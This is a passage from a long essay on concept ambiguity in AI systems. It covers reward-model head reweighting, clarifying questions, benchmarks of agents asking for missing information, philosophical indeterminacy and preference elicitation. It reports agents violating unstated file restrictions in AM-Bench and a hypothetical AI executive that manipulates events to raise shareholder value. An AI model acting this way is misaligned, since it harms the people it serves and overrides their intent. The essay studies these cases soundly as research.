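| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the average probability for X is 0.43, so the reward model ranks Y above X. The new weights raise that probability to 0.62, which reverses the ranking. DivDis would have kept only head A, which could easily have got both pairs right by luck. Under HyRe, each extra mistake multiplies a head's weight relative to the others by about 0.37, so a head with five more mistakes than the best head has less than 1% of the best head's weight.

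To compare weighting with selecting, Lee and colleagues divided every L_k by a number τ. A very small τ gives nearly all the weight to one head. On part of RewardBench, a standard collection of preference tests, this near-selection was 92.9% accurate with either one example or twenty. The ordinary weights improved from 92.7% with one example to 93.7% with twenty, so they ended slightly ahead.

After twenty examples, the weights were spread over the equivalent of about 43 heads, so it is doubtful that each head represents a distinct reading. The experiments do not identify what any head learned. Blending makes sense for a preference such as brevity, which comes in degrees, but not for a classifier that should detect either cows or grass.

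### Results with five pairs

The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. The last column uses the test answers to find the best weights, so it shows the accuracy possible with these heads rather than what a user could achieve.

| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 pair | 5 pairs | 10 pairs | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
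| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

As the paper says, HyRe beat the best earlier reward models at both sizes with five labelled pairs per target distribution, but at the smaller size it won by only 0.1 points. RewardBench has 27 data sets, so HyRe used 135 labelled pairs in total, while the original models received none of these. The gain was also uneven. On the hard chat questions, GRM-Gemma2-2B's score fell from 77.2% to 72.5% with HyRe.

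Many of these data sets test skills such as coding or knowing when to refuse a request, and do not represent one person's taste. Other tests came closer but used simulated people. One set had ten invented personas, including a one-year-old who "loves to play with his food".

In a test on human comparisons, the equally weighted heads correctly predicted 50.9% of judgements about which answer was less harmful. Reweighting them for harmlessness raised this to 57.7%, far below the 73.3% of a model fine-tuned on such judgements, so the heads apparently captured only part of what people meant by "harmless". But the reweighted heads correctly predicted 64.2% of judgements about helpfulness, while the fine-tuned model predicted only 32.1%.

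HyRe can take whatever examples a user has already given, or choose the next pair to ask about. One rule picks the pair on which the weighted average of the heads is most uncertain. Another, called BALD, subtracts the uncertainty of the individual heads:

H(Σ w_k f_k(x)) − Σ w_k H(f_k(x)),

where f_k(x) is head k's prediction and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits. If two equally weighted heads both give X a probability of 0.5, the average is as uncertain as possible, but BALD scores the pair at zero because an answer would not favour either head. If one head gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is again 0.5, but BALD gives 0.71 bits.

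Choosing pairs carefully made little difference to accuracy. After five answers, accuracy was 87.0% with random pairs, 86.7% with the uncertainty rule and 87.1% with BALD. After forty, it was 88.8%, 89.8% and 89.0%, respectively. With DivDis, by contrast, one well-chosen label was as useful as about 32 random ones. Random pairs probably did well here because some of the 100 heads disagree about almost any pair, so a random question is usually informative.

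### Choosing a question by what it rules out

BALD measures how much an answer should reveal on average about which head is right. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to written requests, where a language model has to generate the candidates itself.

They divide a request S into requirements R, which any solution must meet, and context. H is the set of all solutions that meet R, and H\* is the set that the person would accept. The request is ambiguous if H contains all of H\* but also contains solutions the person would not accept. One of their examples asks for a program that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], one program returns [4, 3, 5] and another returns [3], and both meet the stated requirement. H corresponds to the training-consistent hypotheses, and H\* to the intended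 concept, except that a person may accept several solutions.

Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the request and is separate from the model's uncertainty. A model may be uncertain about a clear request because the task is hard, or assign high probability to one answer when the request is ambiguous.

The expected information gain of a question q is the uncertainty about the solution now, minus the average uncertainty after the answer a:

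EIG(q) = H[p(h | S)] − E_a H[p(h | S, q, a)],

where h is a solution and H[·] is again entropy. Suppose a model has written eight programs, which cover every combination of three choices: whether to keep one copy of a repeated number, whether to alter the original list or make a new one, and whether an empty list should cause an error. If all eight are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

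| Yes-or-no question | Programs left after "yes" or "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Should one copy of a repeated number stay? | 4 or 4 | 1 bit |
| Should it keep one copy and alter the original list? | 2 or 6 | 0.81 bits |
| Is program 5 the right one? | 1 or 7 | 0.54 bits |
| Should it accept a list of numbers? | 8 or 0 | 0 bits |

The best yes-or-no question divides the candidates evenly. Three such questions, one for each choice, always identify the right program among the eight, while asking about the programs one at a time takes about 4.4 questions on average. A question with four equally common answers would give 2 bits of information, but it may be harder for a person to answer.

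The model samples a set of solutions and several possible questions, works out the answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question that splits the solutions most evenly. It adds the person's answer to the requirements and generates solutions again, so solutions that were not in the first sample can still appear.

Kobalczyk and colleagues first tried this on an animal guessing game, with 20 sampled animals and five possible questions per turn. They scored the model from 0 to 10 by how highly it ranked the right animal. After ten questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 with the information-gain rule and 4.9 when it wrote just one question. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.8 and 5.5 in the same two conditions, but it reached 6.6 when it picked among five of its own questions without calculating information gain.

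Weighting the sampled animals by the model's own probabilities worked worse than treating them as equally likely, with scores of 4.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 6.0 for GPT-4o-mini. HyRe succeeded with unequal weights, but those came from the user's answers. When a model relies on its prior estimate of what people probably want, it can ask questions that are less useful for someone who wants something else.

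The second test used programming tasks from HumanEval and the harder APPS. A yes-or-no question proposed an input and an output, and an open question gave only the input and asked for the output. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests after four questions.

| Tasks and model | Yes/no, unaided | Yes/no, by information gain | Open, unaided | Open, by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
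| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Before any questions, GPT-4o-mini scored about 70% on HumanEval and 35% on APPS. Some of the improvement came from removing programs with ordinary bugs rather than from resolving ambiguity, because each answer also served as a test that later programs had to pass. A reference program gave the answers, so they were always correct. Both models are now old, and the rule helped the stronger one much less on HumanEval.

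### How the three methods differ

| | DivDis | HyRe | Active task disambiguation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why the readings differ** | the loss penalises dependent predictions | each head has its own fixed random network | the language model samples varied solutions |
| **What the person provides** | labels for images | the better answer in each pair | answers to questions |
| **What happens to the readings** | one head stays | all heads stay, with new weights | those that conflict with an answer go |

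Elimination is efficient, but one mistaken answer permanently rules out the intended solution. Under HyRe, the same mistake would reduce the right head's weight relative to competing heads by about 63%, and later answers could restore it. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave wrong answers and "I don't know" out of their model for simplicity.

Sampling from a language model produces less variety than one might expect, because the model tends to repeat certain solutions. Asking for a "diverse, and representative" list raised a measure of variety from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten samples, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty.

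A question in words can settle a whole feature at once. The answer to "Should one copy stay?" applies to every list, while the label [3] for one list leaves the machine to infer the rule. But a person can label an example without understanding how the candidates differ.

### Whether current models ask

Active task disambiguation picks a good question once someone has decided to ask one. It does not determine whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking. Tests in 2026 suggest that models left to decide whether to ask usually guess instead of asking.

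The most recent evidence comes from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models as agents that operate a web browser. Simulated users described 74 tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements, and the agents could ask up to five questions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

The average share of requirements met fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the users' versions. Asking more questions would not have recovered all of this drop. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had worked on what the user asked for and still got it wrong. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was also not enough to recover its loss.

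Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), most of ten older models recognised 60–80% of ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity. When simply told to answer, none asked about more than roughly 5% of them. The title somewhat overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, since many also called clear questions ambiguous.

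Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how much performance drops when models must ask for missing information. Each task had three to five gaps, many of which appeared only once work had begun. With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it found 61% of the gaps and solved 39.3% of the tasks, the best result of four models. Missing one gap means failing the task, so an agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find them all only 14% of the time in a single attempt.

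Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. They suspect that an explicit tool for asking the user makes the difference. Their agents, which ran fairly small models, asked more often when an instruction could refer to several objects, but were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect a shared live system. When agents acted on the vaguest references, 8.6% of their actions changed the right thing and nothing else, compared with 67.9% when the instruction named the object exactly.

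Training can help models ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, vague and clear. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions, and its gains carried over between database and programming tasks. The low rates of asking therefore seem to result more from how developers train and deploy models than from a fixed limit.

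### When every reading shares a mistake

A model that does ask questions can still leave out the most important one. Suppose all eight programs keep one copy of each repeated number, but the person wants repeated numbers removed completely. All eight imply the same answer to "Should one copy stay?", so the expected gain is zero bits and the rule will never choose that question. Three other questions may reduce the eight programs to one, leaving the model with a wrong program and no remaining uncertainty, even though the person answered every question correctly.

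An open question might expose the mistake by luck. If the model is trying to settle some other point and asks what the program should return for [4, 4, 3], the answer [3] will match none of the candidates. A yes-or-no question about a proposed output reveals less, because "no" only rules out the programs that would have produced that output.

HyRe has a similar weakness. If all 100 heads score longer answers higher and the user prefers short ones, every head makes the same additional mistakes. This adds the same number c to every L_k, and the factor exp(−c) cancels out of the weights. The user's complaints about length would therefore not change the weights, although a developer could see from the L_k totals that every head was often wrong.

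Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, came close to testing such a blind spot. In one condition, the instructions left out all mention of a restriction that the agent was supposed to respect, such as a ban on reading certain files. Agents completed 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the restriction in every task they completed. They had a workable plan without knowing about the restriction, so they had little reason to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the few questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate from zero to 3.2%. When the instructions left out the goal instead, the omission was easier to notice, and they estimate that answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%.

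## Whether the person asked has a settled answer

Someone who wants repeated numbers removed from a list knows what they want before a language model asks. DivDis, ACE and HyRe also rely on people having an answer ready. A critic can object that when a concept really splinters, people may not have an answer, and asking them only shifts an arbitrary choice onto them.

1. The labelled data do not decide between the readings.
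2. The person's earlier use of the concept does not decide between them either.
3. So the person's reply is a new stipulation, not a report of what they meant.
4. So asking replaces the network's arbitrary choice with the person's arbitrary choice.

If the readings are completely correlated in the data, then by definition the data can't distinguish between them. The claim about earlier use still needs testing, because earlier use includes far more than the labels: how the person has applied the concept elsewhere, which mistakes they would correct in others, and what they want the concept for. The conclusion also assumes that a stipulation is arbitrary no matter who makes it.

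### A cow in the desert

Earlier use of the word "cow" does settle how to label a cow on sand. The people who labelled the photographs had been calling cows "cows" in barns, trucks and picture books for years, and would have corrected a child who called an empty meadow a cow. When they label a cow on sand, they report something that was true before anyone asked, and the machine gets information that the data lacked.

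The same is true of the coin in CoinRun and of most of the standard tests, so good scores on them do not resolve the objection.

### Heavier on the Moon

Physics has harder cases. Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses what people meant by "heavier than" before Newton. They did not distinguish mass from weight, and they compared objects almost entirely at the Earth's surface, where the two are almost perfectly correlated. A 30 kg rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 10 kg rock on Earth but only about half the weight, because the Moon's gravity is about a sixth as strong. Is the Moon rock heavier, in the old sense of the word?

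Field thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether "heavier than" stood for having more mass or having more weight before Newton. Some of what people said then fits mass better and some fits weight better, and he judges the two sets of statements probably about equal in importance. No third relation is a better candidate. He also doesn't want to conclude that the term stood for nothing, since then nobody before Newton would have been right to call one thing heavier than another. He concludes that it "sort of stood for" both relations without determinately standing for either. A rock with both more mass and more weight than another was still definitely heavier in the old sense.

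The mass and weight example has the same structure as the cow and camel photographs. The Earth's surface supplies the source data, the Moon supplies the target data, and mass and weight are both training-consistent. But unlike someone labelling those photographs, a person from 1600 who labelled the Moon rock "heavier" would not be reporting a distinction they had already made.

Field first made this kind of argument about Newton's word "mass", in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton held that a body's mass does not depend on its motion and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's theory, no single quantity has both properties.

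| | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the same at every speed? | yes | no |
| Does multiplying it by velocity give the momentum? | no | yes |
| Value for a 1 kg body at 60% of the speed of light | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |

At the Earth's orbital speed, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no measurements that could tell them apart. Field concluded that Newton's word "partially denoted" each quantity and fully denoted neither.

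Other philosophers disagree. In *Against indeterminacy* (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine replied that there is strong evidence that Newton's "mass" denoted what relativity calls proper mass, another name for rest mass. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, goes further and argues that relativity has only one mass. A body's energy E and momentum p both depend on who measures them, but the combination

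m = √(E²/c² − p²) / c

does not. In units where the speed of light c is 1, the body in the table has an energy of 1.25 and a momentum of 0.75, and √(1.25² − 0.75²) = 1. In Rivadulla's view, the extra factor of 1.25 belongs to the momentum. Einstein was talking about the same mass as Newton and discovered that momentum depends on it in a way Newton did not expect.

Rivadulla also cites what physicists prefer. Einstein advised against using relativistic mass in a 1948 letter, and the physicist Lev Okun reported in 1990 that most leading physics journals did not use it. But these physicists already knew the difference, and Newton could have had no settled meaning even though they later settled on one. Other physicists were still defending relativistic mass in 1990 and 1991, one of them arguing that it gives a beautifully simple picture of nature. People who argue this way seem to be choosing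 a convention.

Newton's other statements probably favour rest mass, since he defined mass as the quantity of matter in a body, and it would be odd for a stone to gain matter by moving. Field's case is therefore stronger for "heavier than" than for "mass". Armstrong similarly said on AXRP that there were not really several ways to extend energy and inertial mass to relativity. He added that extrapolations in physics may look unique partly because physicists have already discarded the alternatives.

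If Field is right, a stipulation about mass still does little harm. Physicists can write momentum as rest mass times velocity times a correction, or as relativistic mass times velocity, and predict the same experimental results. Field takes a purer case from Robert Brandom, in which an isolated community invents complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\". Nothing could show which of them is our i, because swapping i and −i throughout mathematics leaves every truth unchanged. A translator therefore has to choose arbitrarily, and either choice works equally well.

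The philosopher Timothy Williamson and other "epistemic theorists" hold that a vague word always has a sharp boundary, even if nobody can find it, which would make the claim about earlier use false in every case. They argue that Joe either is rich or isn't, and whichever is true is a fact, so there is a fact about whether he is rich. Field finds this "beyond belief", because it makes the question of whether Joe is rich like a question about the inside of a black hole, which has an answer that nobody can reach. Even if the view is right, it would not help a machine much. If people cannot know where their own word's boundary lies, their answers about borderline cases are guesses, which are no better than stipulations as evidence of what they meant.

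### Honour, Yugoslavia and teddy bears

With values, the choice of reading affects what people do, so stipulating one can be harmful. Armstrong uses the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person could support Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia together, because Croatia was a republic within a communist Yugoslavia. In 1991 Croatia declared independence and was soon at war with the Yugoslav army. Supporting either side now meant opposing the other, and the communist state was collapsing.

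Armstrong calls such preferences strong but underdefined. Someone can care intensely about a thing without knowing exactly what it is. This person might have risked their life for Yugoslavia in 1985 without ever having had reason to ask whether they loved the state, the people in it or the ideal of unity. Others with the same politics would have known at once which side to take. Two people who would have given identical answers in the 1980s can therefore differ in whether their earlier use settles the question.

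Armstrong's slides also use the sentence "Honour is vital". In a society of duellists, an honourable man kept his word, had a good reputation and fought anyone who insulted him. Once courts deal with insults and the law forbids duels, these traits no longer always occur together. Someone who still thinks honour is vital has to decide whether a man who ignores an insult has lost it. Armstrong notes that moralities based on honour, law, religion or the greatest happiness similarly reach many of the same conclusions from incompatible premises. A person's judgements on ordinary cases are therefore weak evidence of which morality they would follow in a new case.

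Armstrong's post *Beyond the human training distribution* tries to put readers in this position. A company trains an AI chief executive on good and bad business decisions to raise the share price. The AI avoids the obvious failures, such as hacking the stock ticker. Instead, it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as companions and personal assistants. Shareholders receive prototypes at their annual meeting. Then, as the AI planned, the public is appalled, the government bans further production, the company closes, and the shareholders are left with the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them status, listen well and manage their social media accounts skilfully.

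This breaks two concepts. One is value to shareholders, which used to mean the share price and now has to include the bears. This change is surprising but not morally puzzling, because someone could estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare it with the lost shares. The other is whether making the bears was wrong. Armstrong expects most readers to react as he did, by wanting more information and time to think. The bears resemble pets, servants and human tissue in a laboratory, and these comparisons suggest different answers. He writes that the conclusion may depend on which analogy comes to mind first and on how the person heard about the case.

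That is a large concession to the objection, because if the order of analogies decides the answer, the person's values did not decide it. But Armstrong describes human values as "under- (but not un-)defined", so on his view they rule out many answers and leave several open. People disagree about the bears, yet hardly anyone concludes that hacking the stock ticker is moral. He made a similar point on AXRP about the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives. He thinks the exchange rate is undefined for people who have not worked it out, but that most of the answers they might give would not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

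### Extending the labels automatically

If people's values leave these questions open, a machine could not answer them by studying the old labels more carefully. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to argue for this. It responds to a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In this problem, a machine predicts what the cameras in a vault will show, and its owners want it to answer truthfully whether a diamond inside is still there, even when a thief may have fooled the cameras.

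The post imagines a procedure that receives a set of easy cases, which people can judge perfectly, and a predictive model with suitable internal computations. The procedure produces a "reporter" that answers yes or no to a question about new cases. It has to meet two conditions:

- The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
- The reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

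Under these conditions, every new "yes" is correct, so the owners can add it to the easy set and run the procedure again with a new predictive model. The next reporter must then get at least one more case right, and so on. If a suitable predictive model can always be found, the conditions together require this process to cover every case, including ones far stranger than any that people labelled.

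The post argues that in very strange cases, people change their concepts according to their goals. A procedure that extended the labels without limit would have to label these cases as people would if they understood them, so it would already have to contain the human way of extrapolating values. The easy set contained only factual questions, such as whether a diamond was in a vault, and no information about how people extrapolate values. The post gives this as a reason to doubt that such a procedure can exist, though its attempt at a formal proof failed.

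It is also hard to build a procedure that stops before the cases get too strange. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond is harmless. To detect that mirroring goes too far for the dog but not for the diamond, a machine needs information about what people want from each.

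Commenters found several weak points in the argument:

- The process might improve forever without covering everything. For example, a reporter that classifies essays could learn to ignore one more blank space at the end in each round and never learn anything else.
- Small errors accumulate. If each new label has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a thousand of them are all right is only about 37%.
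- A machine cannot gain evidence by training on its own guesses. The post's reply is that the original labels might already contain enough information, with the repeated rounds only working out what follows from them.

Another objection seems to me more damaging than these to the argument as it stands, because it concerns the step from facts to values.

The post first restricts its questions to cases with an objective answer, but it draws its conclusion from cases in which the question's meaning depends on what people value. A commenter pointed out that the restriction should have excluded those cases. If they are excluded, the process never reaches them and needs no knowledge of values to answer the rest. Another commenter suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and that a planner could then choose plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe. Someone still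 has to decide which cases are ambiguous, and judging by the mirrored dog, that also takes some knowledge of values.

The argument applies less to DivDis and ACE, because they leave the disputed inputs to a person instead of trying to extend the labels without limit. If the post is right that the missing information concerns values, it has to come from people at some point, and asking them is an obvious way to get it.

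### Whose choice it is

The post uses a paragliding event as an example of a concept changing to suit people's goals. The organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers had several sensible ways to classify this pilot, and they chose among them according to their goals.

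The organisers' choice was a stipulation, but it was not arbitrary in the way a network's choice is. They ran the event, knew why they had drawn the distinction and would have to deal with any accident. A network trained on their records might also treat the pilot as unlicensed, but only because the licence was the easier feature to learn. Even if both gave the same answer, the organisers were entitled to decide, whereas the network's simplicity bias does not justify its answer. This reply accepts that earlier use left the question open but rejects the last step of the objection. When a value is a person's own, their decision about how to extend it can be part of what makes the extension right.

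The reply works only for questions the person has the authority to settle. Shareholders can decide what the teddy bears are worth to them, but not whether the bears' suffering matters. A contractor who labels photographs for a hospital has no special right to decide what "healthy" will mean there, and no individual has the right to decide what "death" means for everyone.

A person with the authority to decide may also lack the necessary knowledge. A dog owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules might approve the operation and be horrified a few days later. The owner's wish for a dog that could eat had settled the question, but they did not know which outcome would fulfill it. A machine that asked the owner only "Is this dog healthy?" would get a sincere answer and still do something the owner did not want.

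### What limits the answer

A second reply is that people cannot stipulate whatever they like, because they have other commitments. *Reward splintering for AI design* lists some of the standards people use when they extend a definition, including consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual and analogy with their other values. Someone who opposes cruelty to animals and believes that the teddy bears can suffer would find it hard to approve of mistreating them. An image classifier that has learned only to separate cows from camels has no such commitments, so nothing else it has learned counts against using the ground. (A large language model has learned a great deal about what people value, which may narrow this difference.)

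Armstrong's best historical example, given on AXRP, is the sentence "all men are created equal". Its writers did not intend it to give women the vote, but he sees a fairly direct path from it to women's suffrage. Campaigners could ask what justified equality among men and whether the same reasons applied to women. That looks more like following an argument than making an arbitrary choice, even though the writers would probably have rejected the conclusion.

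Such constraints can leave more than one answer. Armstrong describes equality before the law as a distillation of many inconsistent feelings about fairness, and thinks that people who started again from those feelings might arrive at a different principle. *Reward splintering for AI design* acknowledges that the standards themselves can become ambiguous. When that happens, Armstrong falls back on his cautious mixture of readings and accepts that there is nothing more to learn.

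On the whole, he thinks people partly preserve their values and partly redefine them, looking back and calling whatever they kept their true values. In his example, wanting sex and wanting children went together until contraception separated them, and many people then kept the first without the second. Most people today think this preserved what mattered, but he expects a survey before contraception would have produced very mixed answers.

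If he is right, a person's feeling that they meant something all along is weak evidence that they did. A person can make a new decision about honour and a year later remember it as what they had always believed.

### Telling a report from a decision

Researchers have no independent set of correct answers to check people's answers against. Armstrong told AXRP that human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards the real human value function, but he also denies that any true essence of human value exists. Researchers could still look for signs that a person had an answer before being asked.

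People who lack the relevant facts can seem undecided, so they should get those facts before being asked to choose. In Field's example, if someone knows everything about Joe's income, assets and debts and still can't say whether he is rich, more facts will not help. A dog owner who learns about the food problem will probably stop hesitating, but someone who still hesitates after learning everything about the teddy bears' capacity to suffer may have no settled view.

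Researchers could then ask the same question several times, weeks apart and in different words. If a person with no settled view answers at random each time, four yes-or-no answers will all agree one time in eight. If the person has a settled view but answers against it 5% of the time, all four will agree about 81% of the time. Four matching answers would therefore be about 6.5 times as likely from someone with a settled view as from someone without one.

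Asking the same person twice can mislead, because someone who made up an answer in January may remember it and repeat it in March. Researchers could instead ask each person once, after randomly assigning half the participants to compare the teddy bears to pets and the other half to compare them to slaves. If 70% of one group approved of the bears and 40% of the other did, at least 30% of people, apart from sampling error, would have answered differently with the other comparison. A control question, such as whether a cow on sand is a cow, would show how much of the variation came from carelessness.

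Stable answers would not be conclusive either, because everyone might share a bias unrelated to what they previously meant, much as networks with different seeds all learn the digit. The most direct test would use records from before the question arose. Researchers could give a Yugoslav nationalist's letters from the 1980s to several readers who do not know what the writer did in 1991, and ask them to predict it. If they could do so reliably, the writer's earlier values had largely settled the matter. Failure would not show the opposite, because the letters might have left out what decided it.

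A deployed system could collect some evidence of this kind with little extra effort by letting people answer "I haven't decided" and by repeating a few questions later.

The difference also affects what a machine may infer from a reply. When someone labels one cow on sand "cow", DivDis can keep the animal classifier and apply it to every other photograph, because the label is evidence of a concept that already covers those photographs. If someone decides after hesitating that one kind of teddy bear is acceptable, they may not have decided anything about a bear with twice as much brain tissue. A classifier that fits their answer will label that bear too, but the machine should ask again before relying on the label.

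## Whether the way of asking decides the answer

Even when people have settled views and report them honestly, the outcome may depend on how the procedure for asking them was designed. The designer decides which readings people can choose from, which example they see, who sees it and what happens when they disagree. If these decisions determine the outcome, asking people has only moved the arbitrary choice from the network to the designer.

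### The example on the screen

Suppose a system has learned the two classifiers that the HappyFaces test rewards, one for the facial expression and one for the printed word. The person who has to choose between them thinks an image is happy only if both the face and the word are, so neither classifier matches their view.

| Image on the screen | Honest answer | Classifier that gives the same answer |
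|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "SAD" | sad | word |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | sad | expression |

The person selects the word classifier if shown the first image and the expression classifier if shown the second. DivDis would show whichever image its heads disagree about most, which depends on details of training unrelated to the person. Showing both images would reveal the problem, because each classifier would get one of them wrong.

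Someone who judges by the expression will select the expression classifier whichever image they see. The choice of image is therefore most harmful when the list leaves out the person's own interpretation.

### Readings that nobody offers

That gap is common when developers collect preferences about chatbots. People usually choose among at most four responses, all written by language models. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want an answer that draws on their faith. If all four responses are secular, they will pick the best secular one, and the data will record a preference for it.

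*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses people prefer with the responses language models give. It surveyed representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had edited to express different values. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. On average, a set of four responses from one model included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and one stressing economic and physical security 30% of the time.

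Telling a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%, so one sentence in a prompt changed which preferences people could express. The figures are approximate because another language model labelled the values each response expressed, with an accuracy of 80–91%.

The examples also determine how much people have to decide for themselves. Annotators often compare pairs of responses using written principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that they need their own judgement only when the principles conflict or favour neither response. A designer can therefore increase or reduce annotators' power by changing the pairs.

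### Counting the replies

Suppose 60% of people hold one reading of a concept and 40% hold another. A single respondent picked at random will choose the minority reading 40% of the time. A majority vote among 15 random respondents will still choose it about 21% of the time, and it takes about 65 respondents to reduce the risk to 5%. DivDis uses 16 labels by default, but if they all come from one person, having several labels corrects only for that person's slips, and the chance that the person holds the minority reading is still 40%.

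A large enough sample removes this luck, but someone still has to choose the rule for combining the replies. Suppose everyone labels the two kinds of HappyFaces image in which face and word conflict, and 40% of people go by the expression, 35% go by the word, and 25% require both to be happy.

| Image | By expression (40%) | By word (35%) | Both required (25%) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
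| Smiling, "SAD" | happy | sad | sad | sad (60%) |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | sad | happy | sad | sad (65%) |

If people vote for a reading, the one based on expression wins. If the same people, with the same opinions, vote on each image instead, both images come out "sad", and the only reading that fits those labels is the one with the fewest supporters. Neither method records how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a vote looks the same whether someone strongly prefers an option or is just breaking a tie.

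The choice of respondents matters too. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe changes in odds. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even with the right mix of groups, a panel's answers would therefore depend on which members of each group were on it.

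Ali and colleagues then trained language models on the ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced the models' toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data, since merging several ratings into one leaves fewer training examples. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. It also cites work on social choice that treats the combining rule as a choice about values.

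Designers may also want to exclude careless respondents. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Removing any group of raters would reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure.

Raters who are each consistent can also be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both could pass every test of consistency, yet a vote between them would combine answers to different questions.

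### Wording, order and layout

The best evidence on layout comes from an experiment by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, keeping the tweets and definitions the same. People marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. The share marked as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the five layouts.

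A seven-point difference can reverse a close vote, though it will not change what people call a cow. Kern and colleagues cite survey research that found opinion questions more sensitive to such effects than factual ones. The way of asking is therefore likely to matter most in cases like the semi-sentient teddy bears, where people are least likely to have a settled answer.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed only the question they asked participants. The participants compared two short routes that a delivery vehicle took in a simple game, and they knew how many points each event was worth. The vehicle could pick up a coin while moving away from the goal, so a bad decision could have good immediate results.

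| Question | People | Effect on answers, compared with the neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | 9 | (neutral question) |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 9 | small shift towards points earned on the route, significant |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 | smaller shift towards good decisions, not significant |

In a second game, which involved chance, a question meant to make people weigh expected results instead moved their answers significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. With nine or ten people per question, these experiments cannot measure small effects precisely, but they suggest that designers may not be able to predict how a change in wording will affect the answers.

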